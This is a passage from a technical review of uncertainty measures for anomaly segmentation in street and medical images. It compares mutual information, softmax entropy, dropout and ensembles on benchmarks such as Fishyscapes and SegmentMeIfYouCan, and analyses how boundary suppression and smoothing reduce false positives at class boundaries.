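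Competition between known classes can also raise mutual information. *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026) used 30 dropout passes on brain scans with several types of bleeding. Mutual information averaged 0.0169 in the lesions and 0.0076 in the background. The paper attributes the concentration of model uncertainty in the lesions to competition between classes, all of which were in the training data.

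### Why sampled models can agree on an unknown object

The models in an ensemble start from different weights but learn from the same images. If flat grey regions low in the frame are nearly always road in those images, every model may learn to label such regions as road and mislabel a grey cardboard box there. Nothing in training makes the models disagree about the box. They usually also share an architecture, so they may generalize to new objects in similar ways.

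Dropout samples have even more in common because they all come from one trained network, and layers before the first dropout layer compute identical features on every pass. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* applies dropout only after the decoder, the part that restores the image to full size, just before the final classification. If the network has already turned a box into road-like features by then, every pass starts from the same mistake.

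In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) found that dropout did worse than ensembles in their experiments. They suggest this is because dropout's predictions all come from one training run. Separate training runs from different starting points produce more varied predictions.

Every sampled model also has the same list of classes. Wimmer and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty can arise because no available model describes the data correctly, and that analyses often omit this source. An object outside the list is an extreme example. For such an object, mutual information measures only how much the models disagree about which of the 19 wrong labels to use.

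### Early results on street scenes

Three studies between 2015 and 2018 established these methods for street scenes. They used networks that are now old, and none measured how well the uncertainty scores detected labelled unknown objects.

Bayesian SegNet adds dropout to SegNet, an encoder-decoder network. Kendall and colleagues tried several positions for the dropout layers on CamVid, a set of street images with 11 classes and only 367 training images. Each dropout layer dropped half its units. In a small version of the network, dropout after every encoder and decoder was so strong that the network fitted even its training images less well.

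Dropout in only the deepest half of the encoder and decoder worked best. It raised mean intersection over union (the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes) from 46.4% without dropout to 55.8%. The position of the dropout layers made little visible difference to the uncertainty maps. They all showed high uncertainty near segment borders and on ambiguous objects such as cyclists and pedestrians.

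The maps for the full network, like softmax entropy, had high values at class boundaries, on distant or partly hidden objects and on look-alike classes. But Kendall and colleagues measured the variance of the sampled probabilities, which is zero when every sample gives the same split, as at pixel A. The samples must therefore have disagreed at the boundaries, rather than all giving the same 50–50 split.

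Average uncertainty was also higher for less common classes, such as signs and bicyclists, as one would expect from epistemic uncertainty. Pixel-wise uncertainty was a good guide to errors, too. The network correctly labelled 99.7% of the most confident tenth of CamVid pixels, compared with 86.7% of all pixels.

Kendall and Gal used a different network, DenseNet, with 20% dropout after every convolutional layer. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty separately, by training the network to predict how much random noise to add to its logits. They then took a network trained on CamVid and tested it on NYUv2, which contains photographs of indoor rooms.

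| Test images | Epistemic uncertainty (logit variance × 1,000) | Aleatoric uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| CamVid streets | 1.36 | 0.111 |
| NYUv2 rooms | 11.8 | 0.264 |

Epistemic uncertainty rose almost ninefold, which supports the claim that it responds to unfamiliar images. Aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled, although Kendall and Gal conclude that it does not increase on such images. They also found that either kind of uncertainty, when modelled alone, ranked pixels by confidence in much the same way, and they suggest that each compensates for the absence of the other.

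Indoor photographs are an easy test of novelty because the whole scene is unfamiliar, whereas a box on a familiar road changes only a small part of the image. The averages also don't show how well a threshold would separate the two sets of images, as Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) point out in *ValUES*. Finally, Kendall and Gal measured variance in the logits, where the softmax effect that hides disagreement at confident pixels does not apply, so their result does not show that mutual information would have risen as much.

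Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, offer more direct support for using mutual information. They modified the DeepLab-v3+ network to build Bayesian DeepLab, which Blum and colleagues later tested on Fishyscapes. Dropout after every convolutional layer made training too slow, so Mukhoti and Gal added only four dropout layers in the middle of the network, one after every four of its 16 repeated modules, each dropping half its units. Bayesian DeepLab's mean intersection over union on the Cityscapes validation images was 78.05%, slightly below the original network's 79.14%.

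In Mukhoti and Gal's example images, predictive entropy was high along the edges of pedestrians and cars. Mutual information was high inside regions that were hard for the network to classify, such as the bonnet of the recording car at the bottom of each frame. Cityscapes has no training class for the bonnet, which makes it somewhat like an unknown object. Mukhoti and Gal take the contrast between the two measures as evidence that mutual information captures epistemic uncertainty.

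The images are only examples, and Mukhoti and Gal's numerical tests concern errors on known classes rather than detection of unknown objects. They divided each image into 4-by-4-pixel patches and called a patch uncertain if its average uncertainty was above the validation average. Predictive entropy from dropout marked 90% of inaccurate patches as uncertain and mutual information marked 67%, compared with 71% for softmax entropy from an ordinary network.

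Many errors occur at ambiguous edges, so the lower figure for mutual information is not evidence for or against its use as an anomaly score.

### Does mutual information measure missing knowledge?

Wimmer and colleagues accept the equation but dispute the usual interpretation of its terms. In one of their two-class examples, a distribution over the probability of the first class represents the model's knowledge. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a common way to represent complete ignorance, predictive entropy is 0.69 nats and average entropy is 0.50, so mutual information is only 0.19.

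If half the sampled models give the first class a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0, mutual information rises to its two-class maximum of 0.69, even though the sample excludes every probability in between. Wimmer and colleagues argue that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance, but mutual information is not.

The objection matters for anomaly segmentation because edges can produce this kind of polarised disagreement. Pixel B, on an ordinary kerb, has a mutual information of 0.49. Complete ignorance, represented by a uniform distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities, would give less than half that with two classes and 0.40 with 19.

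Wimmer and colleagues also question average entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. It averages over models that may all be wrong, so when knowledge is limited it may be higher or lower than the true ambiguity. At pixel C, for example, the average entropy of 0.13 reflects how the models divided probability between two wrong labels. It does not mean the object is slightly ambiguous between road and pavement.

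Small ensembles also have a practical problem. Wimmer and colleagues expect an ensemble of five to ten networks to miss some plausible predictions, which especially affects the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If one in ten plausible networks would label an unknown object differently from the rest, an ensemble of five has a 59% chance of including none of those networks.

Mutual information may still work as an anomaly score despite these objections. A detector only needs unknown objects to score higher than familiar pixels, even if the score doesn't peak under complete ignorance. Experiments have to establish whether unknown objects do score higher.

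### Tests of the separation

Kahl and colleagues tested whether each measure responds to the kind of uncertainty it should in theory. They tested five types of model, including Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of five networks. For aleatoric uncertainty, they compared each uncertainty map with a map of where annotators disagreed. For epistemic uncertainty, they combined the pixel scores into one score per image, then measured how well that score separated familiar images from those in a shifted set.

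The separation worked on artificial 3D images of spheres and cubes. Kahl and colleagues blurred the borders of the spheres and simulated three annotators who drew those borders differently. Measures of aleatoric uncertainty matched the annotators' disagreement much better than measures of epistemic uncertainty did.

The results were less clear on chest scans in which four radiologists had outlined each lung nodule. The radiologists disagreed mostly at the borders. Measures of aleatoric uncertainty did not clearly match this disagreement better than measures of epistemic uncertainty, which often matched it too. So on real images, epistemic uncertainty can include the border ambiguity it is meant to exclude.

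Kahl and colleagues also trained networks on street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and tested them on Cityscapes, which has the same classes. To create ambiguity, they gave each of five classes, including road and car, a duplicate label and used it a third of the time. Measures of aleatoric uncertainty generally matched these ambiguous areas better, but most of the models overemphasised borders.

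On all the datasets, measures of epistemic uncertainty were better than the alternatives at separating familiar images from shifted ones. This supports the decomposition, but only for whole images. In the street test, the change from game images to photographs affected every pixel, and the test included no unknown class. Kahl and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume that a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, or that separating them helps.

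Other work also finds the two estimates hard to separate. Christensen and colleagues cite *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) as one of the studies in which the estimates were often coupled and the measure preferred in theory was not always the best for the task. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating ensembles, has two parameters, each mainly for one kind of uncertainty, but changing either parameter inevitably affects both kinds.

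Christensen and colleagues' own results are more favourable to the decomposition. They tested 19 combinations of methods for the two kinds of uncertainty on three medical datasets in which four or five experts had annotated each image. The shifted images included some with added blur or noise and some from a different camera. For most combinations and tasks, the measure expected to work better in theory did better than the alternative. An ensemble of five ordinary softmax networks did best overall.

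The separation was still incomplete. For every approach except ensembles, the choice of method for aleatoric uncertainty affected the detection of shifted images, which would not happen if the separation were clean. Epistemic uncertainty was also small, averaging less than a fifth of aleatoric uncertainty in every combination that modelled it explicitly, and the problem was worse for dropout than for ensembles. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which epistemic uncertainty shrank as networks grew, so larger models may not help.

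They also argue that the random duplicate labels in ValUES imitate real ambiguity poorly, because a simple hand-written rule could reproduce them perfectly. They reject applying the decomposition to models that have no explicit way of representing epistemic uncertainty, but this criticism does not apply to the ensembles and dropout networks in ValUES.

Boundaries also caused problems in Christensen and colleagues' experiments. Larger segmented regions tended to have higher total uncertainty, so averaging uncertainty over the image could make every large lung nodule look unfamiliar. They therefore divided each image's uncertainty by the length of its predicted boundaries, which gave the best results on the lung scans. This can help decide whether a whole scan is unusual, but it scales every pixel in an image equally, so the kerb would still score higher than the box on the road.

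## How large is the error on benchmarks, and is it always an error?

In the original Fishyscapes comparison, a detector based on softmax entropy wrongly flagged 45% of the familiar pixels in real street photographs when set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. A detector based on mutual information wrongly flagged 39%. These error rates are very high for a system meant to find unknown objects, but a flagged kerb could still be useful to someone who wants to know where the network's labels are likely to be wrong.

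### The original Fishyscapes results

Blum and colleagues computed softmax entropy from a standard DeepLabv3+ network and mutual information from Bayesian DeepLab, which adds dropout layers. Besides Static and Lost and Found, they tested on Fishyscapes Web, a set of Cityscapes images with objects from the internet pasted in. The objects change every three months so that nobody can tune a method to a fixed collection. Each cell gives AP first and then FPR95.

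| Test set | Random score | Maximum softmax probability | Softmax entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 0.3% / 95% | 1.8% / 44.8% | 2.9% / 44.8% | 9.8% / 38.5% |
| Static | 2.5% / 95% | 12.9% / 39.8% | 15.4% / 39.8% | 48.7% / 15.5% |
| Web, March 2019 | 2.6% / 95% | 17.7% / 33.6% | 23.6% / 33.4% | 52.1% / 15.9% |
| Web, June 2019 | 2.8% / 95% | 17.8% / 38.1% | 23.8% / 37.8% | 54.7% / 15.3% |

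Mutual information did better than both softmax scores on every set. With pasted objects, its FPR95 was less than half that of entropy. With real objects, it improved FPR95 by only about six percentage points.

About 0.3% of the scored pixels in Lost and Found are anomalous. At 95% recall, the number of familiar pixels that entropy flags for each anomalous pixel it catches is

$$\frac{0.448 \times 0.997}{0.95 \times 0.003} \approx 157$$

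Because 0.3% is rounded, the true number could be from about 134 to 188. The same calculation gives about 135 for mutual information. On Static, where the objects are larger, it gives about 16 for entropy and 6 for mutual information.

Anomalies are rarer in Lost and Found than in Static, which explains much of the fall in AP. Their rarity doesn't affect FPR95, however, and FPR95 more than doubled for mutual information. Blum and colleagues point out that the Lost and Found scenes look different from Cityscapes, since many show housing areas, industrial areas or large car parks. Pasted objects may also be easier to detect because of traces left by the editing, and Blum and colleagues included real photographs partly to identify methods that detect these traces instead of anomalies.

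### Two scores from two networks

These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from mutual information, because Bayesian DeepLab is a different network from the one that produced the softmax scores and was trained separately. The comparison doesn't include an anomaly detection result for Bayesian DeepLab's predictive entropy, which would have isolated the effect of the score.

Bayesian DeepLab was also less accurate than the standard network, with a mean intersection over union of 73.8% on Cityscapes compared with 80.3%. Mukhoti and Gal had lost only about one point by adding dropout, so how much accuracy falls seems to depend on the details of training.

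Changing the network can reverse the ranking of the scores. When Angus and colleagues compared scores on the cars and auto-rickshaws in their Indian images, mutual information was the best on three of four measures with DeepLabV3+, but one of the worst with PSPNet. In their example image, both networks gave the rickshaw about the same score, but PSPNet gave the ordinary cars higher scores than DeepLabV3+ did.

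### Results on SegmentMeIfYouCan

In 2021, Chan and colleagues tested the maximum softmax probability, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble, scoring the last two by mutual information. They also ran them on two versions of the Lost and Found data. LostAndFound-NoKnown scores only the road and the objects on it. Each cell again gives AP first, then FPR95.

| Test set | AP of a random score | Maximum softmax probability | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
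|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14% | 28.0% / 72.0% | 28.9% / 69.5% | 17.7% / 91.1% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.3% | 15.7% / 16.6% | 3.7% / 50.6% | 1.1% / 77.2% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 0.3% | 5.6% / 40.5% | 14.4% / 47.8% | 0.3% / 90.4% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 0.8% | 30.1% / 33.2% | 36.2% / 36.0% | 2.9% / 82.0% |

Dropout no longer has a clear advantage. It has a higher AP than softmax on both versions of Lost and Found but a worse FPR95, and it does much worse on both measures on RoadObstacle21. The two are nearly equal on RoadAnomaly21, but not on that track's ten validation images, where softmax had an AP of 40.4% and dropout 29.2%.

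The networks differ here too. Softmax used a newer and more accurate DeepLabv3+ with a WideResNet38 backbone, while dropout used an Xception backbone. Dropout took 19.7 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 seconds for softmax on the same graphics card.

The ensemble was barely better than random on the two anomaly sets, RoadAnomaly21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found. An ensemble did best in the medical tests by Christensen and colleagues, but they were looking for shifts that affected whole images. The street-scene result shows that disagreement between separately trained networks doesn't guarantee a useful anomaly score, though other ensembles may still do better on street scenes.

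Other methods now far outperform all of these baselines. Even in the 2021 tests, a network retrained with stand-in anomalies reached an AP of 85.5% on RoadAnomaly21. ContMAV, from *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024), later ranked first on the SegmentMeIfYouCan leaderboard for FPR95 and two of the component measures described below, but only fourth for the area under the precision-recall curve, so which method is best depends on the measure. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* still lists Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan among the widely used benchmarks, but argues for tests with more varied weather and driving conditions.

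### Counting objects instead of pixels

In pixel measures, a cow near the camera can outweigh dozens of distant boxes. Chan and colleagues therefore also count components, which are groups of touching pixels with the same label. Pixels that touch only at a corner belong to the same component. The default procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the threshold that gives the highest pixel-level F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
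2. Group the flagged pixels into components, and discard those smaller than 500 pixels in the anomaly track or 50 pixels in the obstacle track.
3. Measure how well the flagged components cover each real one.
4. Measure what share of each flagged component is anomalous.

For step 3, let $k$ be a real component, $P$ all the flagged components that overlap it, and $A$ the pixels of the other real components. The adjusted intersection over union is

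$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap P|}{|(k \cup P) \setminus A|}$$

Removing $A$ avoids a penalty when one flagged area covers two sheep standing close together. For step 4, the positive predictive value (PPV) of a flagged component is the fraction of its pixels that are anomalous.

A real component counts as found if its sIoU is above a limit $\tau$, and a flagged component counts as a false positive if its PPV is $\tau$ or less. With TP, FN and FP now counting components, the summary score is

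$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

Chan and colleagues average this over 11 values of $\tau$ from 0.25 to 0.75.

These measures penalise a detector that finds only an object's outline. Suppose an unknown object is a square 100 pixels wide, and the detector flags a ring that extends 4 pixels to either side of its edge. The ring covers 1,536 pixels of the object and 1,664 pixels of the road. The sIoU is 13%, so the object counts as missed at every value of $\tau$. The ring's PPV is 48%, so at $\tau = 0.5$ the ring also counts as a false positive.

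The table gives the counts at $\tau = 0.5$ and the average $F_1$ over all 11 values.

| Score | RoadAnomaly21: found of 262 | False components | Average $F_1$ | RoadObstacle21: found of 388 | False components | Average $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 29 | 714 | 5.9% | 62 | 1,503 | 6.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 37 | 1,391 | 4.9% | 13 | 2,784 | 1.0% |
| Ensemble | 29 | 1,511 | 3.4% | 23 | 3,768 | 1.3% |

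Softmax found about one in nine objects in RoadAnomaly21 and produced about seven false components per image. Dropout had nearly the same AP but almost twice as many false components. A real car would probably do worse, because step 1 uses the test labels to choose the threshold.

The ensemble's result depends heavily on discarding small components. Without that step, it had more than 1.5 million false components on RoadAnomaly21, or about 15,000 per image. This looks more like scattered noise than flagged outlines, which would mostly form long connected strips. It may happen because mutual information is almost zero wherever the networks are confident, so that tiny numerical differences determine how those pixels rank.

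### Where are the false positives?

AP and FPR95 don't depend on where the false positives are. If every false positive along a kerb moved to the middle of the lane, both numbers would stay the same, but the car would be much more likely to brake unnecessarily. Component measures distinguish one large false alarm from many small ones, but they don't record location either.

Boundaries alone are unlikely to explain an FPR95 of 45%. In a 2,048 by 1,024 pixel image with no void pixels, that rate means about 940,000 familiar pixels are flagged. A boundary band 8 pixels wide would need to be about 117,000 pixels long to cover them, or 57 times the width of the image, so the flagged area almost certainly includes large regions away from any boundary.

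The threshold has to be this low because the model is confident in the interiors of some unknown objects, and removing the peaks at kerbs would not raise the scores in those interiors. Boundaries probably make up a larger share of the false positives at stricter thresholds, where only the pixels with the highest entropy remain. False positives at those thresholds lower AP.

Suppose the boundary band contains 10% of the familiar pixels and the detector flags every pixel in the band. At a false positive rate of 45%, the band accounts for 22% of the false positives. At a false positive rate of 10%, it could account for all of them. The share of the error due to boundaries therefore depends on the threshold, so a study would have to measure it at several thresholds.

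Class boundaries stood out in all the example outputs that Angus and colleagues showed, so they wrote a filter to remove the boundaries. Their performance measures generally improved by only about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small gain is consistent with most of the error lying away from class boundaries, but a filter that removed boundaries poorly, or erased parts of unknown objects, would give the same result.

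Chan and colleagues break down their results by object size, object type and road surface, but not by distance from a class boundary or from the camera. The results by road surface still provide a clue, because RoadObstacle21 scores only the road area. The AP of the maximum softmax probability was 69.3% on dark asphalt after rain, 43.4% on grey asphalt, 11.7% on a cracked road and 2.1% where the sun reflected off a wet road. On separate images taken in snowstorms, it was 1.6%.

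Some of this variation may come from differences in obstacle size, which also affect AP, but none of it can come from the outlines of buildings and trees. Chan and colleagues suggest that cracks and leaves can trigger false positives, and that a network may wrongly flag wet or gravel roads as anomalies because they differ from its training images.

### How masks change the result

A mask determines which pixels the evaluation scores. In the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set, about 19% of pixels are void. RoadObstacle21 leaves out 61% and LostAndFound-NoKnown leaves out 85%, mostly because they exclude everything outside the road.

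The road-only masks remove some boundaries completely and keep only one side of others. At a kerb, they exclude the pixels on the pavement side but keep those on the road side. A score with an uncertain band 4 pixels wide on each side of the kerb therefore gets half the penalty it would get in a fully labelled scene.

The two versions of Lost and Found suggest how much the mask matters. Maximum softmax probability had an AP of 5.6% on the Fishyscapes version, which scores the whole scene, and 30.1% on the version that scores only the road. Part of the increase is automatic, because anomalies make up 0.8% of the scored pixels in the road version and 0.3% in the Fishyscapes version.

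If recall and the false positive rate had stayed the same at every threshold, the higher share of anomalous pixels alone could have raised AP to at most about 14%. The rest of the increase must have another cause. Removing buildings, vegetation and their boundaries from the scored area may be one, but the two sets also contain different images, so the comparison isn't a controlled test.

For Monte Carlo dropout, the same limit is about 32% and the actual AP was 36.2%, so the change in the anomalous share could explain most of the increase in AP. This would make sense if fewer of dropout's high-scoring false positives were away from the road than softmax's.

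With the surroundings masked out, FPR95 for softmax fell only from 40.5% to 33.2%. A detector that caught 95% of the anomalous pixels would still flag a third of the ordinary road.

A road-only mask is reasonable for a system that only has to decide whether the lane is clear, if it can reliably find the road. But a good result under such a mask doesn't show that a method can tell an unknown object from a class boundary. Masking out a band around every known boundary would improve the result further without any change to the detector.

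### Finding the network's own errors

Blum and colleagues also tested how well the scores identify pixels the network mislabelled. They used difficult images from several driving datasets, including scenes in fog. Anything outside the Cityscapes classes was void, so the test covers errors on familiar classes, not unknown objects.

The table includes the largest value of Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, where a positive is a mislabelled pixel. This value is 0 for a random score and 100% for a perfect one.

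| Network and score | Mean intersection over union | AP | Maximum J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random score | 45.5% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Standard, maximum softmax probability | 45.5% | 67.4% | 43.6% |
| Standard, softmax entropy | 45.5% | 68.4% | 43.5% |
| Bayesian DeepLab, mutual information | 30.3% | 70.4% | 40.7% |
| Bayesian DeepLab, predictive entropy | 30.3% | 73.8% | 41.6% |

The two Bayesian DeepLab rows are directly comparable because they cover the same network and the same errors. Predictive entropy also includes the average entropy of the sampled predictions, which responds to ambiguity between known classes, and this made it better at finding errors. Mukhoti and Gal's test on image patches supported the same conclusion.

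Flagging boundaries can therefore be useful for this task. Suppose a network mislabels 5% of all pixels, and its probabilities at a kerb are accurate. Where it gives road and pavement 50% each, its label disagrees with the annotator's half the time. A person checking those pixels would find ten times as many errors per pixel as in a random sample. In an anomaly test, all of those flagged pixels would be false positives.

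Blum and colleagues don't report boundary pixels separately, so their result supports the value of ambiguity in general. The link to boundaries comes from other work. For example, Some and Namboodiri found that many errors lie along object edges, where entropy is also high.

The AP column doesn't show that Bayesian DeepLab is better at finding its own errors than the standard network. AP rises with the share of positives, which here are the pixels a network mislabels. Bayesian DeepLab segments these images much less accurately, so it probably has more mistakes to find. If it mislabelled half the pixels, even a random score would have an AP of 50%, above the standard network's actual 38.9%. The standard network's two scores do slightly better on Youden's J, which doesn't depend on the share of positives.

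Some anomaly detectors can't be used to detect misclassifications. One Fishyscapes method adds a "void" class to the network and uses its probability as the anomaly score. Blum and colleagues left it out of the misclassification detection test because a high void score itself causes the misclassification it is supposed to detect.

### The edge of an unknown object

A pixel on the edge of an unknown object is both ambiguous and novel, but a benchmark has to label it as part of the object or not, or exclude it. Fishyscapes Web deliberately includes mixed pixels, since Blum and colleagues made the borders of the pasted objects slightly transparent to blend them into the street.

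The right score for these pixels isn't obvious. An ambiguity score may be high on both sides of the boundary. A score that measured only novelty would probably fall gradually from the sheep to the road, so a strict threshold would miss part of the sheep and a loose one would include some road.

Edges matter most for small objects. In a square object 16 pixels wide, the outermost layer contains 60 of the 256 pixels. To reach 95% recall, a detector that flags the whole interior must also flag at least 48 of those 60 edge pixels. If it flags the entire object and a one-pixel border of road around it, precision is 79%. For a square object 100 pixels wide, the same error leaves precision at 96%.

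A flagged strip of road beside a sheep still shows the car where the sheep is, unlike a flagged strip along an empty kerb, but AP and FPR95 penalise both equally per pixel. The component measures penalise small errors around a real object less. With one extra layer of pixels around the 16-pixel square, sIoU and PPV are both 79%, so the object counts as found at every value of $\tau$ and the extra pixels don't count as a separate false alarm.

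## Can boundary false positives be removed after scoring?

A segmentation network's label map shows where predicted classes meet, so a program can lower the anomaly scores there without retraining the network. Jung and colleagues made this one of the three steps in their 2021 method, standardized max logits. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, the boundary step raised AP by four percentage points but lowered FPR95 by less than one. Rescaling the scores separately for each class lowered FPR95 far more.

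### Standardizing max logits by class

Because the range of max logits differs from class to class, Jung and colleagues first put the classes on one scale. They run the trained network on its training images and collect the max logits of all the pixels it labels as class $c$. These have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A test pixel with max logit $L$ and predicted class $\hat y$ then gets

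$$S = \frac{L - \mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}$$

The anomaly score is $-S$, the number of standard deviations by which the max logit falls short of the average for its predicted class.

Suppose max logits average 14 for "road" and 8 for "train", with standard deviations of 1.5 and 2. An unknown object that the network labels "road" with a max logit of 11 has an anomaly score of 2, while a typical train has a score of 0. With raw max logits, the train would look more anomalous, because 8 is less than 11.

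Standardizing doesn't change the order of pixels that share a label. If the network labels a kerb pixel "road" with a max logit of 10, its anomaly score is 2.7, so it still ranks above the object. Standardizing may still remove some boundary false positives in other classes. Most of a pole's pixels lie near its edge, so the average for "pole" already includes the low max logits there, and the max logit at an ordinary pole edge isn't far below that average.

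### Overwriting the scores near a boundary

The second step, iterative boundary suppression, replaces the scores near a boundary with scores from slightly farther away:

1. Mark a band 8 pixels wide, 4 on each side, wherever the predicted class changes.
2. Give each band pixel the average score of the non-band pixels in the 3 by 3 square around it. Only pixels at the outer edges of the band have such neighbours, so only they change.
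3. Narrow the band to 6 pixels, so that the pixels just updated count as non-band pixels, and repeat step 2. Then do the same at widths of 4 and 2.

Read literally, the paper's formula would put up to 8 pixels on each side of the boundary in the band. But *Supplementary for Standardized Max Logits* explains that each round should narrow the band by one pixel per side, which is also as far as a 3 by 3 average can reach.

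The table shows invented anomaly scores for a strip of 12 pixels across a kerb. The network labels pixels 1 to 6 "road" and pixels 7 to 12 "sidewalk", the Cityscapes name for pavement.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After width 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
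| After width 6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After width 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After width 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In one dimension, each pixel at the edge of the band has only one neighbour outside the band and takes that neighbour's score. A threshold of 0.8 would flag pixels 4 to 9 before suppression and none afterwards.

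The band follows the boundaries between predicted classes because two logits tie where the predicted class changes, even if the network has put the kerb in the wrong position. It does not correct for ambiguity inside a region. If the network labels a whole overgrown bank "vegetation" by a narrow margin over "terrain", no predicted boundary crosses the bank, so the scores in its interior are unchanged.

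### Smoothing the rest

The third step, dilated smoothing, is meant for stray high scores away from boundaries and for any that suppression has left behind. It replaces each score with a weighted average from a 7 by 7 grid of pixels. The weights follow a Gaussian curve whose standard deviation is one grid step, so a point $\Delta i$ rows and $\Delta j$ columns from the centre has the weight

$$K = \frac{e^{-(\Delta i^2 + \Delta j^2)/2}}{2\pi}$$

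"Dilated" means the grid points are spread out, here 6 pixels apart, so the grid spans 37 pixels. The centre pixel has a weight of about 16%, and the four nearest grid points have just under 10% each.

Smoothing has to come after suppression. Suppose a line of kerb pixels scores 3.0 and everything around it scores 0.2. When smoothing averages the scores around a road pixel 6 pixels from the kerb, that line gets 24% of the weight, so the road pixel's score rises to about 0.9. If suppression ran afterwards, it would copy scores inward from pixels whose scores the kerb had already raised. When Jung and colleagues smoothed without any suppression, FPR95 rose slightly, which they also attribute to boundary scores leaking into ordinary regions.

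### What each step contributed

Jung and colleagues measured the steps on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set.

| Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 18.77% | 38.13% |
| Standardized | 27.61% | 15.46% |
| Standardized, with suppression | 31.63% | 14.58% |
| Standardized, with smoothing | 36.00% | 15.65% |
| Standardized, with both | 36.55% | 14.53% |

Standardization accounts for 22.67 points of the 23.60-point drop in FPR95, but only half the gain in AP. The table doesn't show where standardization removed false positives. They may have been in the middle of trains and buses, as the class ranges would suggest, or along the edges of poles and other narrow objects.

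Suppression acts only in the boundary band, so its effect is easier to locate. It cut FPR95 by 0.88 points. In a 2,048 by 1,024 image, excluding the 19% or so of pixels that are void, that is about 15,000 fewer false-positive pixels, or a strip 8 pixels wide and 1,900 pixels long. Most street images contain far more boundary than that. But this is a net change, because suppression also alters the scores of unknown objects and so moves the threshold. The larger effect on AP fits the earlier argument that boundaries matter more at strict thresholds than at 95% recall.

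Much of suppression's benefit to AP also overlaps with smoothing's. Adding suppression after smoothing raises AP by only 0.55 points. In the supplement, with smoothing on, going from one round of suppression to four raised AP from 36.26% to 36.55% and lowered FPR95 from 15.48% to 14.53%. A fifth round lowered FPR95 further but reduced AP, so the authors stopped at four.

The number of rounds and the spacing of the smoothing grid were chosen on these same validation images. On the hidden Lost and Found test set, AP was 31.05% and FPR95 was 21.52%, still much better than mutual information from Bayesian DeepLab.

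The full method also reduced FPR95 on five other backbones and architectures, from 36–51% with max logit to 17–30%. AP improved less consistently. With EfficientPS, a network that also separates individual objects, it rose only from 3.8% to 5.9%. On Road Anomaly, a dataset of web photographs, FPR95 fell from 64.9% to 49.7%, but AP barely changed, from 24.4% with max logit to 25.8% with the full method.

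The method is also fast. On one graphics card, the network alone took 60.5 milliseconds per image and the full method took 75.0. Suppression accounted for most of the difference.

### Why the local steps need standardized scores

When Jung and colleagues applied suppression and smoothing to the maximum softmax probability, FPR95 rose by 3.24 points. When they applied both steps to raw max logits, FPR95 rose by 2.60 points and AP fell by 1.45.

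They attribute the result for max logits to classes having different ranges. For example, a road might have max logits of 14 next to a train with max logits of 8. If 30% of the smoothing weight at a road pixel falls on the train, the smoothed value is 12.2, which makes ordinary road look more anomalous. After standardization, typical pixels of both classes score about 0, so mixing them does little harm.

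For the softmax probability, they point to overconfidence, which makes unknown objects hard to distinguish from familiar ones. Smoothing can make this worse because softmax squeezes confident probabilities close to 1. In the earlier table of interpolated logits, the unknown object had a maximum probability of 99.75%, so its anomaly score was 0.0025. If one of the four nearest grid points around a confident road pixel lands on an ambiguous pixel with a probability of 50%, smoothing raises the road pixel's anomaly score to about 0.05, which is 20 times the object's.

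Suppression can also remove the only sign of an unknown object. If the network confidently labels a sheep "person", the high scores form a ring around the sheep's outline. Suppression then replaces the part of the ring that lies on the sheep with the low scores from its interior, so the threshold must drop further to reach 95% recall. Jung and colleagues report only the combined effect of the two steps on these scores, so it isn't clear which step harmed the results more.

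### The effect on ordinary labels

A false positive also costs the car a correct label. Jung and colleagues measured this loss on Cityscapes with mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, with TP, FP and FN now counting that class's pixels,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

and mIoU is the average over the 19 classes. They set each threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in the Lost and Found validation set, then relabelled every Cityscapes pixel above it as unexpected.

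| Anomaly score | mIoU |
|---|---|
| No threshold | 80.33% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 19.22% |
| Max logit | 26.19% |
| Full method | 68.65% |

With either baseline, detecting nearly all the obstacles makes the rest of the segmentation almost useless. The full method preserves most of it but still loses nearly 12 points, which is a large drop.

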